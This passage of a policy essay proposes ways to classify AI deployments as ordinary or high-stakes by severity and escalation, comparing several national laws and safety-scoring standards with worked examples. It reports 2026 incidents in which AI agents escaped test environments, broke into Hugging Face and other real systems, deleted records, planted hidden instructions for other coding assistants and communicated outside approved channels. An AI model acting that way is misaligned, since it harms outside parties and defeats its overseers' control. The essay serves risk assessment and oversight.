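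The fourth category requires no injury. It applies only when a model has used deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face break-in meets all these conditions. The agents evaded their restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide the evasion. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the incident arguably fell outside the test. The higher risk of catastrophe is the hardest condition to meet, because the break-in injured no one and did little financial damage. Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer often cannot know whether the conditions hold until someone has investigated, which reporting is supposed to make possible.

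European law may have treated the same event differently. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act, though similar incidents in future may not be. OpenAI told European regulators about the Hugging Face incident. According to Soares, however, it did not submit a required report about an earlier escape, in May, in which its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

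A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, by contrast, defines loss of control too broadly. The definition, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its operators intended. Read literally, it would cover the wiped database and many ordinary software errors.

### South Korea and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its *high-impact* category covers AI that could significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas, which include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring and lending. A company must review in advance whether the system it offers is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm its answer. Confirmation gives the company more certainty, but it is optional, so a careless company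 can skip it. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) groups the Korean law with the EU's as laws that regulate AI through product safety. Like the EU, South Korea has separate safety duties for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power.

Canada grades automated decisions instead of only listing them. Under the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department answers a questionnaire about each system, and the answers place it at one of four levels:

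| Level | Impact | Reversibility and duration |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief |
| II | Moderate | Probably reversible and short-term |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual |

The impact can be on people's rights, health or economic interests, or on an ecosystem. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

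An assessor could borrow Canada's wording on reversibility almost unchanged. Duration is less useful, because it measures how long the effects of a decision last rather than how hard it would be to stop the system. The directive also bases its levels on the effects of a system's decisions, not on the damage a malfunction could do. Refusing someone asylum can have permanent effects even when the software works perfectly, while a system that makes trivial decisions could do great damage if it malfunctioned with access to a critical database. The directive excludes systems in test environments, although nearly all the incidents Bouke audited happened in tests or training.

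### The laws side by side

The last column shows whether response time and cascading failure affect the classification itself. Once a system is classified, some of these laws require monitoring or a way to intervene, but these requirements do not help a policymaker choose the class.

| Law | What it classifies | Who classifies | Main criteria | Response time and cascades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Use | Provider | Listed uses and product safety | Neither |
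| EU general-purpose rules and Code of Practice | Model and its risks | Provider, with the Commission able to designate models | Capabilities and training computation | Both, when a provider identifies further systemic risks |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Use | Federal agency | Effect on rights or safety | Neither |
| California SB 53 | Developer and incident | Developer | Training computation and revenue; injury, damage or deception | Neither |
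| South Korea's AI Basic Act, high-impact rules | Use | Company, which can ask the ministry to confirm | Listed areas; effect on life, safety or basic rights | Neither |
| Canada's directive | Automated decision system | Federal department | Severity, reversibility and duration | Neither |

In every row, the organisation that would bear the burden of a stricter class makes the initial judgement or supplies the facts for it. The training-computation thresholds leave it the least room for interpretation, because a regulator can check a count of calculations more easily than a claim that a risk is insignificant. But these thresholds don't account for where people use the model.

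### A hiring tool and a research agent

Suppose a retailer uses AI to score 200,000 job applications a year. Annex III lists this use, and the tool profiles applicants, so it is high-risk and the provider cannot use the exemption. After a faulty update, the tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 20, most of them over 50. The retailer takes three months to notice, by which time the tool has wrongly rejected about 2,500 people.

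That is a serious wrong, and some of the jobs have gone to others. But the retailer can switch the tool off in minutes and have recruiters reread the applications. The harm grows steadily with each batch and does not spread to other systems, because nothing else depends on the scores. If many employers bought the same tool, it could shut the same people out of a whole industry. That might be severe enough to meet the first mark of a high-stakes setting, but people could still correct or stop the tool at any time. The classification could change if the tool were an agent with wide access to the retailer's network.

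In the earlier example, an AI company uses an agent, the flawed grader, to mark its next model's practice answers. Neither Annex III nor South Korea's list includes this use. The US and Canadian governments' internal rules do not apply either, because the company is not a US federal agency or a Canadian government department.

Laws that apply regardless of how a model is used come closer to covering the agent. The EU's duties for general-purpose models could cover it, unless it falls under the research exemption. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, which covers this agent better than any of the lists does. But the grading flaw would probably not be a reportable incident in California when it occurred, because it would have injured no one and an ordinary fault involves no deception.

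So the hiring tool is in the stricter legal class although it is unlikely to cause a loss of control, while the research agent is in no use-based class. These two cases cannot show how often the legal categories fail. Legal and practical classes sometimes agree, as with a system that runs a power station, which would be high-risk under European law and high-stakes by the two marks.

### Why laws on rights and products miss escalation

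Laws that protect rights deal with decisions about individuals, such as whether someone loses a job, a benefit or a visa. These laws have to ensure that the decision was fair and that the person can challenge it, so it makes sense for them to list the decisions that matter most in people's lives. Whether a hiring tool could disable a data centre is much less relevant to that purpose. Unlike an unfair decision about someone's job, a fault in AI research may harm no identifiable person for months.

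Product-safety law starts with a manufacturer, an intended purpose and a sale. That works for a lift, which stays in its shaft and does one job, so the manufacturer can test it in close to real conditions. An AI agent can take on new tasks and act through any system it can reach, and it may do damage before anyone sells it. This makes older rules hard to apply. Gori gives the example of the EU's Product Liability Directive, which lets manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will. If an AI system escaped, courts would have to decide whether it is enough that the company did not want the escape, or whether to examine what the company had done to prevent it.

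Lawmakers also had practical reasons to prefer lists. A provider can check whether "recruitment" is on a list without studying its customers' networks, and two providers with the same product will usually get the same answer. Response times and dependencies differ between customers and can change without the provider's knowledge, so a law that based the provider's duties on them would be harder to comply with and enforce.

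A policymaker can still reuse much of what existing laws provide. A provider's legal file should describe the system's intended purpose, which helps with the first entry in the record of a setting, and Canada's levels include ready wording for reversibility. A high-risk label is a good reason to examine a setting early, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that the setting is safe. A system can go unlabeled because its task is narrow, even if it has broad access, because it belongs to an unlisted area, or because it never leaves the company that built it.

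## Turning the judgements into a class

An assessor who has judged how bad a failure could be, and whether it would unfold faster than people could stop it, still needs a rule for turning those judgements into a class. Four rules are common: checking a fixed list, requiring that every criterion be met, taking the highest score on any criterion, and combining the scores. These rules can put the same setting in different classes.

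### Lists and joint requirements

A fixed list of high-stakes fields is the quickest rule, and two assessors who use it will usually agree. But a list that includes "military" covers an archive scanner as well as a targeting system, and a list that omits AI research misses a model that grades its successor. Lists are better for deciding which settings to examine first than for classifying them.

Requiring every criterion keeps the class small, but one wrong judgement is then enough to exclude a dangerous setting. If assessors recognise each criterion 80% of the time when it is met, and their mistakes are independent, a rule requiring two criteria includes 64% of the settings that meet both. A rule requiring five includes only 33% of the settings that meet all five.

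### The highest score

US federal agencies classify a system by its highest score. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004), they rate the harm that would result if someone disclosed the system's information without permission, altered or destroyed it, or cut off access to it. Each rating is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic, which includes loss of life.

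NIST works through the example of a control system that distributes electricity to a large military installation:

| | Disclosure | Alteration | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system, highest in each column | Low | High | High |
| Whole system, after managers' review | Moderate | High | High |

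The managers raised the disclosure rating because a leak about the control system itself could do more damage than a leak of either kind of data. A companion standard, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), then applies the highest rating in the last row to the whole system, which makes it high-impact. NIST's reason is that a breach of one kind usually leads to the others.

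This rule rarely misses a severe failure, but it puts too many systems in the top class. The power system starts with the strictest set of safeguards, including those against disclosure, although its managers rated the impact of disclosure as only moderate. US national security agencies avoid this by keeping the three ratings separate. According to CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), separate ratings match safeguards to systems more precisely and reduce the need for later adjustments.

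The problem grows with the number of criteria. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores AI agents on twelve dimensions, including autonomy and the sensitivity of their data. If each agent had a 10% chance of reaching the top tier on each dimension, independently of the others, a highest-score rule would put 72% of agents in the top class.

Connections between systems make classification harder. Route Fifty's *When systems are connected, can any be called low impact?* (2009) raised the question for government computers, whose barriers were becoming more porous. If every system took the class of whatever it connected to, a library on a city's network could end up in the same class as the city's water pumps. A system should take on another's class only if a failure could pass between them, for instance because one can change the other's data.

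### The combined score

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, car makers rate each hazard for severity (0 to 3), exposure (0 to 4) and controllability (0 to 3), then combine the scores. Exposure is how often a car is in a situation where the fault would matter. Confusingly, a high controllability rating means that people could hardly control the car. The part of the standard that covers this analysis, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), is due for revision.

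The standard gives the classes in a table, but adding the three ratings gives the same result as long as none is zero. A total of 7 is class A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D, the strictest. A total below 7 needs only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a car's brakes fail when the driver brakes hard in heavy traffic. The crash could kill (3), drivers are often in this situation (4), and they could do little about it (3), so the total is 10 and the class is D. Suppose instead that a fault makes the car swerve during an emergency manoeuvre at motorway speed. This is just as deadly and hard to control, but drivers seldom make such manoeuvres, so exposure is 2, the total is 8, and the class is B. Car makers repeat this for many driving situations and give the hazard the strictest class they find.

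A combined score is flawed because a low rating can cancel a high one. A fault that could kill (3), but only in a very rare situation (1) and with fair chances of control (2), totals 6 and gets no safety class. That is tolerable for a car crash, which kills a few people at most, but much less so for a failure that could kill thousands. The severity scale stops at fatal injuries, so it gives both the same rating.

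An assessor could extend the scale so that each step represents ten times as much harm as the one before. If the other ratings also rose in tenfold steps, adding the ratings would be equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent, which is roughly what the expected-harm formula does.

Controllability is harder to carry over. Shastry (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment in Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that it no longer applies when a car drives itself. Many AI agents also have no human operator, so comparing response time with time to harm is a better substitute because it doesn't assume one.

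### When the harm is slow

Stix and colleagues propose two criteria for high-stakes settings, severe harm and likely escalation, and seem to require both. Their list of such settings includes AI research, but it may not meet the second criterion, because a fault that passes from one model to the next spreads too slowly to count as a "rapid and unavoidable" cascade. If so, either AI research doesn't belong on the list or the second criterion is too narrow.

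I think the mark is too narrow. Stix and colleagues themselves call loss of control a "creeping problem", because it can be hard to say when people lost control. A definition that covers only fast failures excludes gradual ones, which fit this description best.

One fix is to accept settings that meet the mark for either severity or escalation, but the class would then fill up with settings that don't need to be in it. AI research would qualify on severity alone, but so would the land registry, where staff have 23 days to spare. An office assistant that wrongly moved 4,000 meetings in a minute would qualify on escalation alone, though it would cause little more than an afternoon's confusion.

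The other repair is to keep both marks but widen the second, so that a malfunction escalates if serious harm is likely to become irreversible before people stop it. This can happen because the harm develops quickly or because it is hard to see. People might have more than a year to catch the flawed grader's mistakes, but the extra time doesn't help if they have no reason to look. The registry stays out of the class as long as its weekly audit works, and the office assistant stays out because its failure is not severe.

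The wording of the second mark partly allows for this. Stix and colleagues give complexity and short response times as examples of the features that matter, so an assessor can add poor visibility, but the word "rapid" would have to be removed. Other schemes already treat these features together. The TrustX framework puts "irreversible or cascading" actions in a single top tier, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) counts the maturity of an organisation's means of detection as one of the factors that determine risk.

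The second repair is better, although poor visibility may reflect the operator's bad record-keeping more than the setting, and a harmless-looking tool could land in the strict class because it lacks a log. The first mark still keeps out tools that could do no severe harm. Operators of other tools can get them out of the class by installing the log, which is a good result.

### How likely escalation has to be

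Neither mark says how likely escalation must be. One way to decide is to apply the high-stakes label only when the safeguards that come with it prevent more harm than they cost:

*threshold = yearly cost of safeguards ÷ share of expected harm they prevent*

If the safeguards cost $2 million a year and cut expected harm by 60%, labelling a setting high-stakes saves more than it costs when the expected harm is above $3.33 million a year. In the earlier comparison, the ordinary setting had an expected harm of $29,980, so the safeguards would cost $2 million to prevent about $18,000 of harm. The high-stakes setting had an expected harm of $140.2 million, so the same safeguards would prevent about $84 million.

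The same figures show how small the escalation probability, *p*, can be before the label stops paying. With the high-stakes setting's malfunctions and losses, the break-even point is where:

*10 × [(1 − p) × $20,000 + p × $1.4 billion] = $3.33 million*

This gives a *p* of about 0.00022, or 1 in 4,500. The earlier example assumed 1 in 100, so the true value could be 40 times lower without changing the class. In the ordinary setting, where a severe loss is $1 million, about one malfunction in three would have to escalate.

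The phrase "likely to escalate" is therefore misleading, because when the possible loss is very large, the label can be justified even if escalation is quite unlikely. With a severe loss of $140 million, the break-even probability of escalation would be about 1 in 450.

The 60% is a guess, and safeguards often prevent less harm than their designers hope. If they prevented only 10% of the harm, the threshold would rise to $20 million, and the high-stakes example would still be seven times that. The cost is also easy to understate, because it should include what people lose when safeguards slow down a useful system.

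#### When nobody knows the probability

Often nobody can say whether the escalation probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and an operator's record won't settle it. To be 95% confident that the probability is below 1 in 4,500, an operator would need about 13,400 malfunctions in a row without an escalation. At ten malfunctions a year, that would take more than 1,300 years.

An assessor can still compare the plausible range with the break-even point. The label is justified if the whole range is above that point and unjustified if the whole range is below it. If the range includes the break-even point, the decision depends on how much each mistake would cost. Suppose the probability in the high-stakes example is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, expected harm is about $340,000 a year, and applying the label wastes about $1.8 million. At 1 in 100, leaving the label off forgoes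 a net benefit of about $82 million. The label is then worth applying if the assessor gives the 1 in 100 figure more than about a 2% chance of being right.

Taken too far, this argument would put every setting in the strict class, since anyone can imagine a 2% chance of disaster. The assessor should have to explain how the disaster could happen by naming the access the AI system has, the connection through which the failure would spread, and the reason people would not stop it in time. If the assessor can't yet do this, the concern justifies further investigation but not putting the setting in the strict class.

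Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI policy. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. A provisional label eases this dilemma a little. The operator applies the safeguards for, say, six months and uses the time to run drills and test the automatic limits. If the measured response time is well under the time to harm, the label lapses.

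### Four deployments

The four deployments below are invented. Suppose a policymaker calls a failure severe if it could kill ten people, cost $140 million, or cut 100,000 people off from an essential service for a day. The $140 million threshold is the widened one.

| | Library help desk | Theatre scheduler | Dispatch agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible failure | $1 million in fines wrongly cancelled | Four deaths | 30 deaths and $400 million | A dangerous model passes its safety tests |
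| Severe? | No | No, but close | Yes | Yes |
| Time to harm | Weeks | 3 hours | 3 minutes | About 15 months |
| Response time | 1 day | 40 minutes | 12 minutes | Unknown |
| Escalates? | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| **Class** | Ordinary | Ordinary | High-stakes | High-stakes |

#### A library help desk

The assistant answers questions about opening hours and books. It can read the signed-in member's account, renew loans, and cancel fines of up to $20. Members act on its answers directly, and the librarian on duty can switch it off. One copy of the product serves the city's 50,000 members.

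If the AI cancelled a $20 fine for every member, the library would lose $1 million. Staff would see the missing fines in the next day's accounts and could restore them from a backup. Neither mark applies, and no plausible number of malfunctions would bring the expected harm near the threshold.

The result depends on what the assistant can access. If its login gave access to every member's borrowing history, a leak could permanently expose what 50,000 people read. A policymaker might then want a threshold for privacy, which the three measures above don't include. If the same login could change records in the city's other departments, the assessor would have to redo the assessment with those departments included in the record.

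#### An operating-theatre scheduler

A hospital uses an AI system to decide the order of surgical operations. The system reads patients' records, which it cannot change, and updates the theatre list. The blood bank and the wards also use this list to know what to prepare. A nurse coordinating the theatres checks every change, day and night, and can go back to scheduling on a whiteboard.

The worst credible case is a weekend on which the system ranks several urgent patients too low, nobody corrects it, and four of them die. Four deaths is below the threshold of ten but above a threshold of one, so the severity judgement depends on which threshold is used. The second mark is clearer, because an urgent patient can wait about three hours before the delay does lasting harm, and the coordinator needs 40 minutes to spot and replace a bad list.

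The setting is therefore ordinary. If the hospital stopped staffing the coordinator's post at night and a doctor on call needed four hours to sort out the list, the second mark would apply. If 40 hospitals bought the same product, one faulty update could cause up to 160 deaths, and the first mark would apply. Both changes together would make the setting high-stakes, but either alone would not. The hospital should check that the coordinator reads the lists.

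#### A power-plant dispatch agent

Dispatch means deciding how much electricity each power plant produces. This agent sets the output of eight plants, with a total capacity of 4,000 megawatts, and sends its instructions straight to their controls. Engineers in the control room can take over, but they need about 12 minutes to notice a fault, understand it and act.

In a heatwave with little spare capacity, a wrong instruction could shut down all eight plants. Protective equipment would start cutting off customers within three minutes. At $10,000 a megawatt-hour, leaving 4,000 megawatts of demand unmet for ten hours would cost $400 million. The heat might also kill 30 people during the outage, so both marks apply.

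The expected harm confirms it. If the agent malfunctions five times a year and the grid is under this kind of strain 2% of the time, a severe event would happen once every ten years on average. The expected loss would be $40 million a year, 12 times the threshold. The true figure could be higher, because strain may also make malfunctions more frequent.

The setting would become ordinary if a separate device, tested under strain, kept the agent from moving total output by more than 200 megawatts in 15 minutes, and the grid's reserves could always cover that much. Engineers would then have time to take over before anyone lost power. Making the agent an adviser would help less if engineers had only seconds to accept its advice.

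#### A coding agent inside an AI company

Three hundred copies of the agent edit the code that trains and tests the company's next model. Automated checks run on every change, and staff read roughly one in 20. The head of research can stop the agents within an hour, but that does not undo the changes they have already made.

The main concern is that a change by the agent weakens a safety test without anyone noticing, and the company releases a model the test would otherwise have caught. If this raised the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, it would add $1 billion of expected harm. Nobody can measure so small an increase, so the figure only shows how little added risk is enough to reach the severity threshold. The stronger reason to call the failure severe is that the agent can edit the tests the company relies on when it decides what to release, so the path to harm is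 easy to identify.

Nothing in the setting would reliably reveal the fault, so the response time is unknown and faster off switches wouldn't help. The agent could leave the class if it lost access to training and testing code and worked only on something like the company's expenses software. It might also leave if reviewers with independent tools repeatedly found planted faults within a month. Finding 28 out of 30 would be encouraging, though planted faults may be easier to find than those a model makes.

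Giving the coding agent other kinds of access could make the setting worse. Stix and colleagues warn that a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate itself resources or widen its own privileges. With that access, the agent could cause a fast failure as well as a slow one.

#### The same cases under other rules

The other rules would have classified these deployments differently. This list contains critical infrastructure (including health), the military and AI research.

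| | Library help desk | Theatre scheduler | Dispatch agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Ordinary | High-stakes | High-stakes | High-stakes |
| Both marks, fast failures only | Ordinary | Ordinary | High-stakes | Ordinary |
| Highest score | Ordinary | High-stakes | High-stakes | High-stakes |
| Car-style score | No class | C | C | No class |
| Both marks, widened | Ordinary | Ordinary | High-stakes | High-stakes |

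The car-style scores are the oddest. The scheduler and the dispatch agent both total 9. The scheduler gets 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 2 for controllability, while the dispatch agent gets 3 for each. The dispatch agent's failure is harder to stop, but this is cancelled out by the rarity of grid strain, and four deaths get the same severity score as 30. The coding agent injures nobody directly, so its severity is zero and it gets no class.

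The list and the highest score give the same results as the widened marks for everything except the scheduler. A policymaker who would rather be too strict than too lax could reasonably use either the list or the highest score, and accept that hospitals will spend money on safeguards they may not need.

### Refuse, restrict or allow

The class should determine how much an operator has to prove before using the system. In an ordinary setting, the operator can go ahead with normal safeguards. In a high-stakes setting, use should be restricted by default, and refused if no restriction makes the remaining risk worth taking. A few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, should be refused outright.

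To decide what to restrict, Stix and colleagues suggest considering, for each affordance, whether the task requires it, what actions it would make possible, and which of those actions a narrower permission could block. The dispatch agent needs a connection to the plants, but not unlimited authority over their output. The coding agent may need to read the safety tests, but it rarely needs to change them.

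*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) proposes requirements for systems in each tier. Critical-tier systems, such as clinical AI and infrastructure control, would need a formal safety analysis, independent red teaming and, where the law provides for it, a regulator's prior approval. This tier could well include the theatre scheduler. Moderate-tier systems would need standard tests and automated monitoring, and low-tier systems would need only a light self-assessment. Nobody has yet tested the scheme in practice.

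The class and the decision should stay separate. In the federal process that NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004) describes, the category determines only an agency's first set of safeguards. The agency adjusts them to local threats and costs, and a named official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Keeping the two separate lets an assessor report that a setting is high-stakes without appearing to veto it. If a high class always meant refusal, assessors would come under pressure to assign a lower one.

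### Who should decide

Operators have a financial incentive to choose a low class. Suppose the operator in the high-stakes example pays for all the routine failures but only 1% of the cost of a severe one, and customers and the public bear the rest. Its own expected loss is about $1.6 million a year. The safeguards would cost $2 million and save it less than $1 million, so it would do better without them, although society as a whole would lose more than $80 million a year.

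Fixed requirements put pressure on the choice of class. US law, for example, allows no waivers from NIST's minimum requirements, so an agency that wants a lighter starting set of safeguards has to argue for a lower category. Several AI laws also let companies make the first judgement about their own systems.

But operators also know things that no regulator does, such as who answers the phone at night. A workable division is for the operator to write the record and propose a class. Someone who doesn't pay for the safeguards would then confirm the class whenever the worst credible case is at least a tenth of a severity threshold. Under that rule, an outside reviewer would check the classes proposed for the scheduler, the dispatch agent and the coding agent, but not the one for the library.

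Spot checks can cover the rest. If a regulator audits one low classification in 20 each year, and a false one saves the operator $2 million, the fine has to exceed $40 million to make cheating unprofitable. Few regulators can fine a small utility that much, so most would need to audit more often.

Outside reviewers will tend to classify settings too high, because people blame them for disasters but seldom for useful systems that never went into service. Operators should be able to appeal with measurements, such as drill results or a tested limit, but not with assurances about their culture.

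### When to review the class

Stix and colleagues recommend reassessment at fixed intervals and whenever the risk profile changes. The record of the setting makes such changes fairly easy to identify. A new connection, a new permission, a more capable model, many more copies or the loss of the person who can stop the system should each prompt a review. Any drill in which people took longer to respond than the time to harm should also prompt one.

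Some warnings come from outside the setting. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. It grades the evidence on levels from 0 to 5. The last column below is a suggestion for using the levels as review triggers and is not part of the institute's proposal.

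| Level | Evidence | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere | Scheduled reviews only |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests | Check whether the behaviour would be dangerous with the access the system has |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on one indicator | Review high-stakes settings that use the model |
| 3 | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern | Review every setting that uses the model |
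| 4 | Widespread incidents, several indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm | Suspend high-stakes use until the review is complete |
| 5 | Controls fail, corrections don't work, and harm occurs at scale | Emergency response |

The levels need adapting before anyone can rely on them. The institute reports that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, research and real use, so a worldwide alarm set at level 2 would always be on. An operator would do better to track each indicator's level in the model it uses and review the class when a level rises.

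Some events are also hard to place. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test, which suggests level 1, but they did measurable harm to another company's live systems, a sign of level 4. When deciding on a review, the harm to live systems matters more than the fact that the agents started in a test.

Nearly all the indicators concern misaligned behaviour, so an ordinary malfunction could do great damage without raising the level. Knight Capital's forgotten program would not have triggered any of them. Operators also need a trigger for ordinary failures, and a simple one is any malfunction that took longer to stop than the time given in the record.

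## The risk that remains in ordinary settings

A setting belongs in the ordinary class when the burden of strict safeguards would outweigh the harm they would prevent. Some expected harm therefore remains, and the classification can be wrong or out of date. This *residual risk* is small in most individual deployments, but it can add up because there are far more ordinary settings than high-stakes ones.

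### Small losses in large numbers

In the earlier comparison, the ordinary setting had an expected harm of $29,980 a year and the high-stakes setting about $140.2 million. But 5,000 such ordinary deployments would together have an expected harm of $149.9 million a year, so a government that examined only the high-stakes setting would miss more than half of the combined expected harm.

Giving all 5,000 deployments the strict safeguards would still cost far more than it saved, but cheap measures can be worthwhile. A measure that prevents 60% of the harm pays for itself if it costs less than about $18,000 per deployment. A model provider that halved the malfunction rate for every customer would prevent about $75 million in harm a year.

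In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a situation *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much. In such a situation, people care only about the AI system's average behaviour over a period longer than they need to collect new data and retrain it. This definition excludes disasters caused by a few bad decisions, but not the harm that builds up gradually from thousands of slightly bad ones that nobody corrects.

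An ordinary setting isn't always low-stakes in this sense. The library assistant's setting is low-stakes because staff can easily reverse any small number of its mistakes. The theatre scheduler's setting was also classed as ordinary, but it isn't low-stakes, because one bad ranking matters enormously to the patient who has to wait.

People can correct gradual harm only if they measure it. In the example, each operator of an ordinary deployment sees a severe event about once in 100 years, so it learns almost nothing from its own record. The 5,000 operators together see about 50 a year, and anyone who pooled their reports could tell fairly soon whether a new model had doubled the rate. But pooling doesn't help with harm that nobody recognises as a failure. Nobody would report the email assistant that gradually makes people anxious, because no single message is a disaster.

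A situation can also stop being low-stakes when many deployments use the same model. If one fault caused a severe event in all 5,000 deployments on the same day, the total cost would be $5 billion, even though each deployment would still look ordinary on its own.

### Tests that reached real systems

An assessor may also class a setting as ordinary because its description is wrong. In 2026, several organisations tested how well AI models could hack simulated networks, and some of the models acted against real companies and people. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's September assessment of four cases, and the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

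| Test | What the testers expected | What the setting was | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research models | Agents cut off from the internet and from one another | Agents could reach one another, OpenAI's research systems and the internet | Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data and made some private test data public |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | A simulation without internet access | The open internet | 15 outside systems installed a malicious package, and the model entered a security company's database |
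| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | A simulation with a fictional target | The open internet, with a real company of a similar name | The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An Anthropic research model | A simulation without internet access | The open internet | The model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
| An early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | A simulation without internet access | The open internet | The model broke into outside systems |
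| UK AI Security Institute, mainly Mythos 5 | A simulated network, with internet access for downloading tools | As expected, but agents also used the internet to target real people | None found; attempts to plant malicious code failed |

OpenAI and Anthropic were wrong about what the models could reach. An operator can often catch that mistake before a test starts by trying to contact an outside address from inside the test environment. The UK institute had opened the internet connection on purpose but misjudged what the models would do with it, so this check would not have caught its mistake.

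None of this harm comes near the thresholds for a severe failure. But the UK institute says that several cases came close to causing more harm, and that preventing it depended on human vigilance. A maintainer of the software project refused the malicious code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment, but a less careful reader might have run it.

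The organisations also differed in how long they took to notice. The UK institute's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. One of OpenAI's teams saw agents using an unapproved message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what the board meant. They fixed the problems they knew about, and tests resumed. Agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 case in August, about seven months after it happened. The time-to-stop test would count all these delays as time to notice, which operators can easily underestimate when they believe that nothing can get out.

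#### How often it happened

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs with that model (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and five other models never did in 44 runs.

The 21% failure rate (nine of 43 runs) is less certain than the sample size suggests, because the nine failures were not all independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them. Some of the prompts also contained an error that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so the error can't fully explain the failures.

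Anthropic's search produced a much lower rate, about one run in 69 million. After finding the fourth case, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts, and a first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review. It found no other case as severe as the four it already had, which involved seven runs in total. The rates differ mostly because the two organisations counted different things. The UK institute ran one hard hacking task with the internet open and some safety filters off, while Anthropic's transcripts included a great deal of training and testing unrelated to hacking. An ordinary office assistant probably misbehaves in this way much less often than once in five tasks, but Anthropic's figure is not an estimate for office assistants either.

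### One deployment among 22 incidents

Bouke's table of 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 allows a rough comparison between tests and deployments. Twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests, three in training and one in deployment.

Incidents in tests are more likely to be published than incidents in deployments, so the 21-to-1 ratio of published cases doesn't show that tests are 21 times as dangerous. Bouke included an incident only if there was a primary source, such as a report by the developer, the evaluator or a government body. AI companies and safety institutes keep transcripts, search them and publish what they find. A retailer whose agent deletes a supplier list has little reason to publish anything. If AI developers disclosed half of their incidents and ordinary businesses disclosed one in 1,000, the 21 published cases from tests and training would represent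 42 real ones, and the single deployment case would represent 1,000.

The table is good evidence that tests can cause real harm, but very poor evidence that deployments are safe. Even a complete count of incidents would have to be divided by the number of tasks or tests to give a rate. A thousand incidents in a billion deployed tasks would be a lower rate than 42 in a million tests. Bouke describes the counts as counts within the collection, not figures for all AI use. Two of the 22 were also designed experiments whose effects stayed inside the test environment.

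The single deployment is the coding agent that wiped a production database in July 2025. That failure was contained, but this doesn't mean such failures usually are. The same action could have caused severe harm if a hospital or a dispatcher had relied on the database.

Several of the other incidents suggest that giving the agent a way to stop would be an easy safeguard to add to ordinary deployments. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command failed because of a configuration error, and the model tried to give up seven more times. Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. Bouke found that only one of the 22 reports mentioned whether the agent had any mechanism for stopping, and in that incident the mechanism failed.

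### From an ordinary system to a critical one

An unimportant system can lead an agent to a very important one. In OpenAI's incident, agents depended heavily on an internal service for installing software packages, which few assessors would have ranked as most dangerous. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, where they found nothing useful but gained a base for later attacks. In the Mythos 5 case, one of the 15 systems that installed the package led the model to the security company's database.

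An agent can also cause harm through other AI systems. The UK institute found that one agent had tried to leave hidden instructions where it expected automated coding assistants to read and follow them. An assistant deployed only to tidy code could then have carried out an attack.

Classifying systems one at a time tends to miss this risk. Suppose a utility has 200 ordinary tools, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of leading a malfunctioning agent to the pump controls, where the damage would cost $140 million. The expected harm through each tool is $140,000 a year, far below the earlier $3.33 million threshold for strict safeguards. But the expected harm through all 200 is $28 million a year, and if the tools' risks are independent, the chance that at least one leads an agent to the pumps is about 18% a year.

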